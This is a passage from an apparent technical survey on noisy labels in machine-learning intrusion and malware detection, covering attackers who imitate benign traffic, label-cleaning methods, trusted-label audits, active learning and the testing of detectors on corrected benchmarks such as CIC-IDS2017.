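If the developer takes all 695 labelled attacks and a random 695 unlabelled records, the sample would contain about 668 overt attacks, 50 mimics and 672 benign records. If the mimics are mixed evenly with the benign records, the densest group looks benign and the most distant group consists of overt attacks. The seven classifiers learn to separate those two groups and label the mimics benign. This removes all 30 correct labels on mimics, as neighbour voting did.

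*Low-Quality Training Data Only?* excludes malicious traffic that has the same distribution as benign traffic, and recommends more detailed features and a new training set for that case. It does not establish how far attackers can imitate benign traffic while keeping their attacks effective.

The density assumption can fail without any imitation, because thousands of infected machines that send nearly identical messages form a dense group. There is little danger if the labeller recognises them, since the density model then doesn't train on them, but if the labeller misses them, RAPIER may treat them as the most typical normal traffic in the dataset.

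The researchers checked their assumption on 500 normal and 500 malicious connections from each of three datasets and found the normal ones were denser. However, they first reduced the features to one dimension with t-SNE, a plotting technique that can distort densities. The detection results are better evidence that the assumption suits these datasets. The assumption also depends on the features, since RAPIER's F1 fell to 0 with two alternative feature sets.

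### Synthetic attacks near the benign boundary

RAPIER generates synthetic records meant to help with attackers who gradually make their traffic look more normal. It creates malicious records just outside the main body of normal traffic, others far from all the training data, and normal records just inside the boundary to limit false alarms. It uses five separately trained generators to add variety.

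The boundary depends on the estimated density of normal traffic. RAPIER places nearby synthetic attacks where this density is between the 10th and 20th percentiles of the values for normal records, if known malicious records are rare there. A tenth of the records it considers normal fall in that range, so the boundary runs through real, slightly unusual normal traffic. The researchers report that infrequent normal behaviour sometimes caused false alarms.

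To measure the benefit, they trained detectors on correct labels with and without the synthetic records:

| Test data | Recall without | Recall with | Precision without | Precision with |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DoHBrw | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| IDS | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| IDS with DoHBrw attacks | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Company traffic, trained on 2017 and tested on later years | 0.21 | 0.96 | 0.43 | 0.64 |

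The gains on later company traffic are impressive, but records near the boundary may not have caused them, because the detectors used all three kinds of synthetic record together. Of the three public test sets, the largest gain was on IDS with DoHBrw attacks, which the paper describes as less similar to normal traffic than the IDS attacks. The synthetic attacks placed far from the training data may account for most of that gain.

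Boundary records should still help with partial imitation. Suppose 100 of the running example's 300 mimics lie at the edge of the shared region, alongside only 50 benign records. Synthetic attacks there could make the detector flag that edge, which would catch 100 mimics and raise 50 false alarms. The other 200 mimics lie among 2,650 benign records. Extending the synthetic attacks to cover them would add 2,650 false alarms, so only 7% of the additional flags would be correct.

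When attackers imitate benign behaviour completely, there is no such edge. Synthetic attacks can't help a detector separate records that have the same features, so a detector that flags half of the imitating attacks also flags half of the benign records around them.

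## Obtaining labels that imitation cannot change

None of the methods described so far can find the 270 mimics labelled benign in the running example, because they rely on the same features and labels that the disguise has corrupted. Finding them requires trusted labels, which come from evidence that imitating benign features cannot change. Such labels are hard to obtain, so a developer can usually get only a few hundred and has to choose carefully which records to check.

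### Sources of trusted labels

| Source | Main cost | Delay | Attacks it tends to miss | How attackers can influence it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged attacks | A test network and people to attack it | None | Techniques the dataset's makers didn't think of | Switch to other techniques |
| Honeypots | Running and isolating decoy systems | Until an attacker arrives | Attacks aimed at one organisation | Avoid the decoy, or send it harmless traffic |
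| Outcomes, such as disputed payments | Little, if the business already records them | Weeks or months | Losses nobody notices, and attacks the detector blocked | Keep each theft small |
| A second view, such as host logs | Collecting logs and matching them to records | Little | Activity that neither view records | Tamper with the logs, or imitate benign behaviour there too |
| Expert reverse engineering | Specialists' time | Days or longer | Attacks that never reach an expert | Make the code slow to analyse |
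| Waiting before labelling | Almost nothing | Months | Attacks that nobody ever identifies | Replace each variant before engines catch up |

Whoever stages an attack knows which records belong to it, however benign they look. But staging can leave traces that real attacks lack. *Living-Off-The-Land Command Detection Using Active Learning* (Ongun, Tian and colleagues, 2021) studied attackers who misuse programs that come with Windows, and scored each word in a command from 0 to 1 by how strongly it suggested an attack. Two of the words that scored 1 were "aptsimulator" and "attackiq", which came from authorised exercises that test an organisation's defences. Real attackers have no reason to type either word. A team that stages attacks should therefore remove such traces and ask some of its attackers to copy what administrators normally do.

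A honeypot is a decoy system with no legitimate users, so almost anything that contacts it is suspicious. The label depends on where the traffic arrived, which the attacker's disguise doesn't change. However, honeypots provide no examples of normal activity. If a developer combines honeypot attacks with benign traffic from an office, a detector may learn only to tell the two networks apart.

Outcomes reveal some attacks that looked harmless at the time. A fraudulent payment can resemble an ordinary purchase in every recorded feature, yet the cardholder may still dispute it and trigger a chargeback, in which the bank reverses the payment. A chargeback isn't proof of fraud, because some customers dispute payments they really made. A blocked payment produces no outcome, so the company never learns whether its detector was right to block it. The company could find out by letting a small random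 share of these payments through, though some would be fraudulent. After a confirmed breach, investigators can work backwards to the connection that let the attacker in, if the organisation still has the logs.

A second view records the same event from somewhere else, as in the earlier example of recording which program opened a network connection. Ongun and colleagues found that even experts sometimes couldn't tell from a command alone whether someone was misusing Msbuild, a Windows programming tool. They suggest adding records of network activity and of which program started which. An attacker who controls a computer may be able to alter its logs, so logs are more trustworthy if the computer sends copies elsewhere immediately.

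Experts can label a program by reverse engineering it, which means taking it apart to find out what it does. *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection* (Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2015) estimates how much a limited supply of expert reviews would improve a detector retrained every week. The data covered 1.1 million files that users submitted to VirusTotal over two and a half years. Without reviews, the detector caught 72% of malware at a 0.5% false-positive rate. This rose to 77% with ten reviews a day and to 89% with 80 a day, or about one for every 15 files.

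The study simulated its reviewers with antivirus scans made at least eight months after each file appeared. Its results therefore show the benefit of getting the engines' eventual verdicts early, but not how well experts recognise malware that engines never detect.

### Waiting before labelling

Waiting gives antivirus companies time to discover a disguise. One study that Miller and colleagues cite found that 66% of malware was detectable within a day and 93% within a month. Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025), in *EMBER2024*, turned waiting into a labelling procedure for 3.2 million files:

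1. Record each file's antivirus results within 24 hours of its first submission to VirusTotal.
2. Look up the file again at least 90 days after that submission. If it seems benign, make sure that its latest scan took place at least 30 days after submission.
3. Label the file malicious if five or more unrelated products flag it, and benign if none do.
4. Discard the files in between.

EMBER2024 includes a separate set of 6,315 malicious files that every antivirus engine initially missed. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) reports that the detection model released with EMBER2024 detects 94.48% of malware in the ordinary test set at a 1% false-positive rate, but does substantially worse on those files.

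However, every file in that set was eventually recognised by at least five products. The same procedure labels a mimic benign if it still evades every product. Discarding files with one to four detections also removes some of the most promising files to investigate.

Waiting also leaves the newest attacks without settled labels when a developer needs to train on them. When Miller and colleagues trained their detector on labels collected months later, its measured detection rate was 91% instead of 72%, but no deployed detector could have had those labels in time. The 80 simulated reviews a day recovered most of that difference, which suggests that a team should wait for labels on most files and have a few reviewed early.

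### How many hidden attacks an audit finds

Suppose a developer can pay for 200 investigations of benign-labelled records in the running example, and that the investigators are always right. Of the 9,215 records labelled benign, 305 are attacks, so a random sample of 200 should contain about seven attacks (200 × 305/9,215). The shared region has 2,943 benign labels, 270 of them on mimics, so a random sample of 200 from that region should contain about 18 attacks.

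The targeted sample finds almost three times as many attacks, but it can't find the 35 overt attacks labelled benign outside the region. A developer who wrongly applied its 9% error rate to the rest of the dataset would estimate 845 hidden attacks instead of 305.

To combine targeted and random sampling, divide the records into groups before checking any of them, then draw a random sample from each group. For each one, calculate

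hidden attacks = benign-labelled records in the group × (attacks found / records checked)

and add up the results. If the developer checks 150 records in the shared region and 50 elsewhere, each attack found in the region represents about 20 records and each one found elsewhere represents about 125. On average the estimates are 270 and 35, which are both correct. Treating all 200 checks as a single random sample would give about 650.

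The estimate is unbiased, so it would be right on average over many audits, but the result of any one audit can be far from the true value. In about three audits in four, the sample would contain no attacks from outside the shared region, so the estimated number there would be zero. The estimated total has a standard error of about 94, compared with 115 for 200 records chosen entirely at random.

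Every record must have a known, nonzero chance of being selected for checking. If the developer uses a detector's score to choose certain records for checking, they should count the attacks among them without scaling up, and sample the remaining records at random. Attacks found in other ways, such as through a customer complaint, can go into the training data but not into this calculation.

Investigators' mistakes can also distort the estimate. Miller and colleagues simulated reviewers who recognised 90% of malware and mislabelled 5% of benign files as malware. With 80 reviews a day, the detector still caught 82% of malware. But in a random audit of 200 records from the running example, such reviewers would identify about six attacks and mislabel about ten benign records as attacks, raising the estimate to about 720 hidden attacks. A second investigation of those 16 records, using different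 evidence, should correct most of the false positives with little extra work.

Audits are much less informative when attacks are rarer. Suppose the same 305 hidden attacks were in a dataset 100 times as large. Only about one random audit in 15 would find any attack, and an audit would need 20,000 investigations to find seven on average. If an audit found none, the 95% upper confidence limit would still be about 13,700 hidden attacks. Targeting the shared region, if it had grown in proportion, would raise the chance of finding an attack to about one in six.

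A lightweight automated screen can narrow down the records to check. Miller and colleagues cite MAST, a system that caught 95% of Android malware while sending 13% of harmless apps for resource-intensive analysis. In the larger dataset, a screen that good would raise the expected number of attacks in 200 checks from 0.07 to about 0.5. But mimics are the attacks it would be most likely to miss, unless it used evidence that their disguise didn't cover.

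### Using a small trusted set

Investigators can use a trusted set to estimate how many attacks in a region have benign labels. Suppose they check a random 200 of the shared region's 3,000 records, whatever their labels. They should find about 20 attacks, which gives an estimated true attack rate of 10%, with a standard error of two percentage points. About 18 of those attacks would have benign labels, which gives an estimated miss rate of 0.90, with a standard error of 0.07.

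The direct count gives a far more precise estimate of the true rate than putting that miss rate into the noise equation. As the earlier calculations showed, the equation magnifies small errors in this region.

**Gold loss correction**, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018), in *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks on Labels Corrupted*, introduced, uses trusted labels to estimate a noise transition matrix:

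1. Train a network on the untrusted data to predict observed labels.
2. Run it on the trusted malicious records and average its predicted probabilities. The result estimates how often a malicious record gets each label.
3. Do the same for the trusted benign records.
4. Train a new network on all the data. Apply forward correction with this matrix to the untrusted records, and use the ordinary loss for the trusted ones.

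In one test on CIFAR-10, all mislabelled images from a given class received the same wrong label, and 5% of the data had trusted labels. Averaged over noise levels from 0% to 100%, the error was 6.6% with gold loss correction, 38.6% with forward correction using a matrix estimated from noisy labels alone, and 53.3% with no correction.

In a test closer to the security problem, Hendrycks and colleagues replaced the labels with a weak network's guesses, which were only 40% accurate and depended on the image itself. The correction reduced the error only from 28.3% to 26.9% with 1% of the data trusted, and from 25.9% to 19.2% with 10% trusted.

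In the running example, a random trusted set would give a matrix close to the overall averages, so the corrected network would still underestimate the attacks in the shared region, at about 29 instead of 300. Estimating a separate matrix for the region wouldn't solve this. The first network gives mimics and benign records with the same features the same probability, 0.019, so the matrix would show no difference between the classes. Hendrycks and colleagues assume that the features alone determine the chance of each observed label, whereas the labeller in this example had a little extra evidence. Counting the observed labels of the trusted records avoids the problem, but only if the dataset still contains those labels.

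The trusted set must contain confirmed mimics. If all its attacks were overt, gold loss correction would estimate only about 20 attacks in the shared region, with no sign of the error. The trusted set also needs benign records from that region, or a detector could learn that everything there is malicious.

Developers can also reweight the untrusted records, changing how much each one counts in training. If an audit shows that 10% of the shared region is malicious, the developer can multiply the weight of its 57 malicious labels by about 5.7. Those labels then make up 10% of the region's total weight, and the region ranks above one with a true rate of 3%. Investigators should check the 57 labels first, because 27 are false alarms whose weight would also increase.

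More elaborate methods learn a weight for each record. *Distilling Effective Supervision from Severe Label Noise* (2019) uses a small trusted set to estimate both weights and corrected labels. Hendrycks and colleagues compared their method, gold loss correction, with an earlier reweighting method by Ren and colleagues. In the CIFAR-10 test described above, reweighting had an average error of 21.9%, much better than no correction but worse than gold loss correction's 6.6%. On CIFAR-100, reweighting did worse than no correction.

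### Letting the model choose what experts label

In **active learning**, a model selects records for experts to label, trains on their labels and repeats the process. *Active Learning for Network Intrusion Detection* (2019) describes a system that starts with 1,000 labelled records and has an analyst label up to 100 more. The paper assumes that the analyst's labels are correct, and recommends asking several analysts if they might not be.

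The usual rule is uncertainty sampling, which picks the records for which the model's predictions are least certain. *SAGE* (2025) lists other common rules, such as picking records for which several models give different predictions, or choosing a batch that covers the feature space broadly.

Suppose a network in the running example has learned the observed rates, which are 0.95 for overt attacks, 0.019 for the shared region and 0.01 elsewhere. Of these, 0.95 is closest to one half, so uncertainty sampling would choose all 700 overt attacks before any mimic. The first 200 investigations would correct about ten labels on overt attacks and find no mimics. Several networks trained on the same labels would probably agree about the mimics, so investigating the cases where they disagree wouldn't help much to find them.

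Limiting the choice to benign-labelled records works better. The network would select the 35 mislabelled overt attacks first, then 165 records from the shared region, about 15 of them mimics. This depends on the network having learned the small difference between 0.019 and 0.01. Miller and colleagues also concentrated on apparently benign files, sending reviewers those that the antivirus engines hadn't flagged and their own detector hadn't confidently classified as malicious. They caught 17 percentage points more malware than with uncertainty sampling.

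Ongun and colleagues alternated between uncertain commands and unusual ones. They tested this on 1,987 commands with known labels, starting with ten and adding five per round. These are the average F1 scores over five runs:

| Selection rule | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds |
|---|---:|---:|
| Uncertain and unusual | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Uncertain only | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Unusual only | 0.78 | 0.89 |
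| Random | 0.80 | 0.87 |

Uncertainty sampling alone was no better than random selection at first, and its results varied widely between runs. A security analyst then labeled 50 commands in each of three rounds. The analyst confirmed the model's classification of 58% of the commands in the first round and 73% in the third. But every command in these tests had already matched a hand-written detection rule, so the results don't show whether the system would find attacks that no rule matched.

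Experts can also check the labels that models dispute. In *Enhancing Robustness of On-line Learning Models on Highly Noisy Data*, Zhao, Birke and colleagues (2021) asked for the true label when two models both disagreed with the given one. In a test on attacks against internet-connected devices, with 30% random label noise, they limited these requests to 20% of each batch. Accuracy reached 99.68%, compared with 98.85% when they chose the same number of records at random.

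If experts reviewed the 155 disputed labels from the confident-learning example, they would correct 125 errors and confirm the 30 correct labels on mimics. They would never see the other 270 mimics, because those are labelled benign and the models also predict that they are benign.

### Attacks on the selection rule

An attacker who knows how a model chooses records can influence what the analysts see. Ongun and colleagues point out that an intruder could first run a series of unusual commands, which would make analysts less likely to examine the real attack. They expect analysts would still investigate the computer and discover the intrusion, but did not test this.

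Müller (2022), in *Integrity and Correctness of Machine Learning Data*, a doctoral thesis at the Technical University of Munich, tested a stronger attack on image and audio data. The system trained a small classifier on features extracted by a publicly available network. Müller slightly changed 500 images so that the network gave them nearly identical features, although people could still see that they belonged to different classes. The classifier couldn't tell the images apart, so its predictions for them were very uncertain and the system selected them for labelling.

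The system selected all 500 altered images, although they made up about one in eight of the images available. The simulated annotator labelled every one correctly, but the classifier's accuracy fell from 86% to 35%. With a slightly larger classifier, the system selected 86% of the altered images, and accuracy fell from 84% to 70%. The attacker needed to know which network extracted the features, but not which selection rule the system used.

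Müller found that shifting each image by three pixels before extracting its features disrupted the attacker's small changes and raised accuracy under attack to 84%. The classifier still selected 44% of the altered images, so the attack continued to waste the annotator's time. Applying this defence to security data would require a change that preserves a record's meaning, which may be hard to find for a program file.

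A developer can also limit how many queries come from one account, one computer or one small area of the feature space. Part of the budget should always go to random checks, because an attacker can influence those only by adding many records.

### Spending a fixed budget

A developer with a few hundred investigations to spend could work in this order:

1. **Save what costs little.** Store the original verdicts, rescan older records and collect any outcomes the organisation already records.
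2. **Run the audit.** Check 150 benign-labelled records from the region where mimicry seems most likely and 50 from elsewhere. In the running example, this finds about 14 hidden attacks and gives an estimate of how many remain.
3. **Check disputed labels.** Investigating the 155 disputed labels in the example corrects the overt attacks and false alarms, and confirms 30 mimics.
4. **Compare mimics with their benign neighbours.** The developer now has about 44 confirmed mimics and 163 confirmed benign records from the shared region. Train a classifier on some of them and test whether it can separate the rest.
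5. **Choose between labels and features.** If the existing features separate the two groups, buy more labels in that region. Each additional mimic will take about 11 investigations to find.

If the existing features don't separate mimics from benign behaviour, more labels won't make the detector much better. The developer should look for new evidence instead, starting with whatever the investigators used to recognise the mimics.

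Suppose they relied on a log entry that appears for about two-thirds of the confirmed mimics and for none of the 136 benign records from the random sample. Adding that entry as a feature would let the detector catch about 200 of the region's 300 mimics. With so few benign records checked, the feature could still cause up to about 60 false alarms in the region, at 95% confidence. Adding it is probably a better use of resources than thousands of investigations, as long as the detector can obtain the log for every new record. The developer should repeat the random audit afterwards, because attackers may learn to imitate the new evidence too.

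## Testing a detector when the test labels may be wrong

Developers usually test a detector by comparing its output with the labels of records kept out of training. If the test labels come from the same source as the training labels, attacks that fooled the labeller have benign labels in both sets. A detector that misses those attacks then appears correct.

### How wrong test labels hide missed attacks

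Suppose all 10,000 records in the running example serve as the test set, and a detector flags all 700 overt attacks and nothing else. Its true recall is 70%, because it misses the 300 mimics.

The detector's recall on the original labels is 84.7%, since it flags 665 of the 785 records labelled malicious. The other 120 count as misses, although 90 of them are benign records that the labeller wrongly marked as malicious and only 30 are mimics. The 270 mimics labelled benign count as harmless records that the detector correctly let through.

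After neighbour voting, only the 700 overt attacks have malicious labels, so the same detector has a recall of 100%.

Wrong test labels can also make a better detector look worse. Suppose a second detector uses the log entry described earlier, which 200 of the 300 mimics produce and no benign record does. It catches the overt attacks and those 200 mimics, 20 of which have malicious labels.

| Test labels | Recall without log | Precision without log | Recall with log | Precision with log |
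|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| True | 70.0% | 100% | 90.0% | 100% |
| Original | 84.7% | 95.0% | 87.3% | 76.1% |
| After neighbour voting | 100% | 100% | 100% | 77.8% |

Against the true labels, the log entry adds 20 points of recall and no false alarms, raising the F1 score from 0.82 to 0.95. On the original labels, it adds less than three points of recall and seems to cause 180 extra false alarms, all of which are actually mimics, so the F1 score falls from 0.90 to 0.81. On the cleaned labels, the log entry seems to bring no benefit.

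A limit on false positives makes this worse. The detector with the log has an apparent false-positive rate of 2.3% on the original labels. A team that allowed only 1% would raise the detection threshold until most of those mimics got through.

Anyone comparing cleaning methods should therefore keep the methods away from the test labels, and correct those labels only with outside evidence.

### Why uncertain records belong in the test set

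Some researchers drop test records with doubtful labels, since a wrong label could make a correct detection count as an error. Arp and colleagues argue against this because it causes sampling bias: the remaining records no longer represent what the detector will face. They also consider it a form of data snooping, because it uses information that would not be available in practice. For example, whether antivirus engines will disagree about a file next month is unknown when a deployed detector has to classify it.

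In the running example, confident learning flags the labels of 155 records as likely wrong. Dropping those records removes all 30 correctly labelled mimics. The 665 malicious labels that remain are all on overt attacks, and the first detector's recall is again 100%.

*ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (Kaya, Chen and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect on programs that had run on real computers. The paper called a program borderline if between 1 and 19 antivirus engines flagged it. Borderline programs made up 27.7% of the test set, and dropping them raised the detector's recall from 49.5% to 66.9% at a false-positive rate of 1%.

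Some of the dropped programs probably had wrong labels, so part of the increase may come from the test being more accurate. The rest comes from the test being easier, and the two figures alone aren't enough to tell how much each contributed. A researcher can avoid this problem by keeping the programs with uncertain labels and reporting results on them separately.

### What correcting a benchmark changes

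Test labels should be more reliable when the testers stage the attacks themselves. The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity did this for CIC-IDS2017, a widely used network dataset. It contains over 2.8 million flows, each a summary of one network connection, in 14 attack classes and one benign class.

Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen, in *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, went back to the raw traffic and found mistakes at several stages:

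- **Attack execution.** One attack, DoS Hulk, was supposed to overload a web server by holding connections open. The tool instead asked the server to close them, which made the attack ineffective.
- **Flow construction.** The software that built the flows ended each one when either side signalled that it had finished sending, although a connection stays open until both sides do. The leftover packets became separate, meaningless flows, which made up 25.9% of the dataset. These fragments sometimes caused the software to reverse the direction of a later flow, and some attacks got benign labels as a result.
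- **Labelling.** The makers gave an attack label to any flow between an attacker and a victim during the scheduled period. Many of those flows were failed connections that carried no data. The computers in the botnet, for instance, failed to reach their controller in two out of three attempts.

Engelen and colleagues rebuilt the flows and gave attack flows that sent no data a separate "attempted" label. Their published table lists 447,362 attempted flows, but benign flows fell by the same number when they rejoined the fragments. Relabelling removed only 9,103 flows from the attack classes, so the 447,362 figure is probably a mistake.

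They then trained and tested a random forest on the original and corrected data, counting attempted attacks as benign:

| Attack class | Original flows | Corrected flows | Original recall | Corrected recall | Original precision | Corrected precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Botnet | 1,956 | 738 | 0.45 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Web password guessing | 1,507 | 151 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
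| Cross-site scripting | 652 | 27 | 0.11 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| DoS Slowhttptest | 5,499 | 1,742 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Overall accuracy was 0.99 before and after the correction, but recall for botnet traffic more than doubled. A paper that reported only accuracy would not have revealed the errors. Before the correction, the random forest had learned to recognise failed connections instead of the botnet's actual communication.

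These figures don't isolate the effect of bad test labels, because the corrections changed the training data too. The corrections also made the test easier by moving the empty connections out of the attack classes. The result for cross-site scripting depends on about seven test flows.

*Errors in the CICIDS2017 dataset and the significant differences in detection performances* reports misordered packets, duplicated packets and mislabelled attacks. In *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets*, Liu, Engelen and colleagues (2022) found further errors in how the makers of CICIDS2017 and its 2018 successor ran attacks, calculated features and assigned labels. Liu and colleagues rebuilt the data and published the corrected labelling rules. They recommend that every dataset come with such rules so that others can check them.

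The dataset makers caused all of these errors, and no attacker was imitating benign traffic. But the errors show that a schedule is reliable evidence of who sent a flow and weaker evidence of what the flow contains. A failed connection from an infected computer is an attack record if the detector's job is to find infected computers, but not if its job is to recognise malicious content in a single flow, because the connection contains none. Dataset makers need to choose between these definitions of an attack before they assign labels.

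Reviewers need to be careful when they correct the labels of staged attacks. Engelen and colleagues relabelled flows that sent no data and so couldn't carry most of the attacks. But a reviewer who relabelled every staged attack that merely looked normal would mislabel the attacks that imitate benign behaviour.

### Malware that no engine had flagged

Test labels for malware usually come from antivirus engines, so a high score may only mean that the detector has learned to reproduce the engines' verdicts. In *Experimental Study of Machine Learning based Malware Detection Systems' Practical Utility*, Li, Caragea and colleagues tested detectors on Android apps that no engine had flagged at training time, then used later scans to check which of the detectors' warnings were right.

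The training data reflected what the engines knew in April 2016. It included 15,000 apps that at least ten engines had flagged and 811,649 that none had. The researchers split the unflagged apps into five parts and trained a detector on the malware and one part at a time. Each detector then judged the apps in the other four parts, so every app got four verdicts. An app counted as suspicious if at least two of the four verdicts were malicious. Scan results collected around December 2017 supplied the new labels:

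| Method | Apps flagged | Later flagged by at least 2 engines | Later flagged by at least 10 engines |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Random forest | 1,561 | 791 (51%) | 457 (29%) |
| Random forest after removing suspect benign labels | 2,174 | 1,073 (49%) | 512 (24%) |
| Logistic regression with benign apps treated as unlabelled | 12,093 | 1,715 (14%) | 490 (4%) |

About half of the apps the random forest flagged later had detections from at least two engines, compared with roughly 2.3% of unflagged apps. But it found few of the hidden attacks. By the second scan, about 59,800 apps had gained at least one detection, and 31% of those, or about 18,500, had two or more. The random forest had flagged around 4% of these 18,500 apps.

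Removing suspect benign labels before training helped the detector find 282 more apps that at least two engines later flagged, but it also produced 331 more warnings that the later scans didn't confirm. This is useful evidence for cleaning, because the cleaning method had no access to the later scan results.

In a second test, on newer apps, the random forest flagged 2,221 that no engine had detected by May 2017. By March 2019, at least two engines had flagged 200 of them, or 9%.

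Li and colleagues argue that ordinary precision and recall mean less in this setting, because an unconfirmed warning may be a false alarm or malware that the engines still haven't recognised. They recommend comparing detectors by the number and share of their warnings that later scans confirm. A detector scores higher on these measures for finding malware before the engines do, but not for catching a mimic that the engines continue to miss.

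### Detection on real computers

Kaya and colleagues also tested whether results from a sandbox, an isolated system for running suspicious programs, carry over to the computers people use. An antivirus company had recorded about a million program runs on customers' Windows computers in more than 100 countries during the first half of 2018. The recordings covered about 900 malicious programs and 25,000 benign ones, and the company's earlier checks had not reached a clear verdict on any of them. The test labels came from VirusTotal reports collected about four years later.

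Detectors trained and tested on sandbox recordings caught about 95% of malware at a 1% false-positive rate. On real computers, the best detector trained on sandbox recordings caught about 17%. Training on recordings from real computers raised this to about 49%. Further improvements raised detection on real computers to 22% with sandbox training and 52% with training on real computers.

The researchers attribute this gap mainly to harder programs and to behaviour that varies between computers, and they call the effect of label noise minimal. To test the first explanation, they gave the sandbox test set the same mix of malware families as the real computers. Recall fell from 93.2% to 63.2%, so the mix alone accounted for 30 percentage points. They attribute the remaining gap, between 63.2% and the 49.5% recall of the detector trained on real computers, to variable behaviour.

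The study checked for label noise by comparing its training labels with recent VirusTotal labels, which agreed for 98% of the sandbox programs and 97% of those from real computers. But the training set from real computers contained about 17,000 programs, and only about 500 were malware. A 3% disagreement is therefore about 510 labels, about as many as there were malicious programs. The comparison doesn't rule out a high error rate among the malware, and it can't detect programs that the antivirus engines mislabelled on both dates.

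A second experiment measured the effect on training more directly. The researchers replaced the yes-or-no labels of borderline programs with values between 0 and 1, based on how many engines had flagged each program. This reduces the penalty for disagreeing with a doubtful label. Recall rose by 1.1 points for one detector and 5.7 for another, which is modest compared with the full gap.

They also found a clear case of label noise in programs from the game company Roblox. Six of the 19 programs in the training set were labelled malicious, while all 29 in the test set were labelled benign. The detector gave the test programs an average malware score of 40%.

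The exact recall figures are uncertain because the test set had only about 400 malicious programs, and the researchers also used it to choose the best versions of each detector, which tends to make results look better. But recall was still rising as they added training data, so a company with more recordings might do better. These problems are unlikely to explain a fall from 95% to 17%.

### Why random flips are a weak stress test

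Most tests of cleaning methods start with labels that researchers trust, flip some at random and measure how well the method recovers the original labels. Random flips spread the errors evenly, but when attackers imitate benign behaviour, the errors concentrate among the samples that resemble it.

To compare the two, suppose that the mimics in the running example fool the labeller but form their own group in the features used for cleaning. All benign labels are correct, and 300 of the 1,000 attacks have benign labels. In one test, the researchers choose those 300 at random. In the other, they choose 270 mimics and 30 overt attacks. If each record's 11 nearest neighbours are a random draw from its own group, neighbour voting has these effects:

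| Labels flipped | Overt attacks correct before | Overt attacks correct after | Mimics correct before | Mimics correct after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 300 at random | 490 | 645 | 210 | 277 |
| 270 mimics and 30 overt attacks | 670 | 700 | 30 | 0 |

Both tests have the same amount of noise. When the label flips are random, cleaning raises the share of attacks with correct labels from 70% to about 92%. When the flips are concentrated on attacks that imitate benign behaviour, the share stays at 70%, and those attacks lose the few correct labels they had.

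A noise percentage is hard to interpret unless the reader knows which labels were wrong. Two recent detectors for malware that changes over time illustrate the problem. Both learn from labelled and unlabelled programs and ask analysts to label some of the new ones. *SEED* (Amalapuram, Shresta and colleagues, 2026) reports tests with 10% to 80% label noise, and *CITADEL* (Haque, Kamol and colleagues, 2025) also reports tests of robustness to label noise.

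A test with 80% label noise can take several forms. If researchers flipped 80% of all labels in both classes, ρ₀ and ρ₁ would both be 0.8, and the slope in the noise equation would be 1 − 0.8 − 0.8 = −0.6. The observed labels would then rank records in reverse order, so a detector could succeed only by using other information. If they flipped 80% of the malicious labels and no benign ones, the slope would be 0.2 and the labels would still rank records in the correct order. If they flipped only labels on new programs, the detector could still learn from correct labels on older ones. A reader needs to know which of these tests produced a result before calling the detector robust.

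SEED's defence against noise also relies on wrong labels being temporary. The system stores some past programs and retrains on them later so that it can still detect older malware. It waits a fixed period before storing new programs, which gives their labels time to settle. A mimic that still fools the labeller after that period is stored with a benign label.

CITADEL sends analysts programs that its detector is unsure about or that lie far from any labelled program, so analysts are unlikely to see a mimic surrounded by labelled benign programs. Random label errors would not test this weakness, because they can fall on programs that analysts do see.

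### Testing with errors near benign records

A better stress test puts the wrong labels where imitation would put them:

1. Start with attacks whose labels come from trusted evidence. Set aside a test set with correct labels, and don't clean it.
2. For each training attack, measure the average distance to its ten nearest benign records.
3. Call the closest 30% of attacks "near" and the rest "far". Use the same distance cut-off to divide the attacks in the test set.
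4. Give benign labels to 10% of the near attacks, then repeat the test with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%.
5. Clean the labels and train the detector each time. Repeat with the same number of random flips, and also train on correct labels for comparison.
6. Report recall separately for near and far attacks, at the same false-positive rate throughout.

The share of wrong labels in step 4 matters because a method can switch from helping to harming as it grows. With the 300 mimics in their own group, as before, neighbour voting gives these results:

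| Mimics given benign labels | Correct before voting | Correct after voting |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 270 | 300 |
| 30% | 210 | 277 |
| 50% | 150 | 150 |
| 70% | 90 | 23 |
| 90% | 30 | 0 |

Above 50%, the method destroys most of the correct labels that remain. A researcher who stopped at 30% would miss this and conclude that the method handles imitation well.

The test also depends on which features researchers use to measure distance. If they use the detector's own features, the near attacks will be hard to detect even with correct labels, which is why step 5 includes that comparison. If they use features that only the labeller sees, the test covers attacks that fool the labeller but still stand out to the detector. Running both versions would show whether a method handles only one of these problems.

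This test is still a simulation. The attacks nearest to benign records may be similar to them by chance, and a real attacker could imitate benign behaviour more closely after learning how the detector works. Confirmed attacks from real investigations that imitated benign behaviour make a better test set when a team has enough of them.

### Bounding recall with an audit

When some attacks may be hidden among the benign labels, a single recall figure is misleading. A developer can give a range instead.

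For the detector that flags only overt attacks, the first step is to investigate the 155 records where its output differs from the label. This brings the number of known attacks to 730. The detector flags all of them except 30 mimics, so its measured recall is 95.9%.

Every correction was right, but the new figure is further from the true 70% than the original 84.7% was, because the labels of the other 270 mimics were never disputed.

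Let K be the number of known attacks that the detector catches, M the number of known attacks that it misses, and h the number of attacks hidden among records that it doesn't flag and that have benign labels. Assume that the other flagged records, which already have malicious labels, really are attacks. Then

recall = K / (K + M + h)

Here K is 700, M is 30 and h is unknown. Since 9,180 unflagged records have benign labels, h could in principle be anything from 0 to 9,180, and recall could be anywhere from 95.9% down to 7.1%.

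An audit narrows the range. Suppose investigators check a random 200 of the 9,180 records and find six attacks, about as many as they should expect. The 95% confidence interval for the share of hidden attacks runs from 1.1% to 6.4%, or from about 102 to 589 records. Putting these numbers into the formula gives

- 700 / (700 + 30 + 102) ≈ 84%
- 700 / (700 + 30 + 589) ≈ 53%

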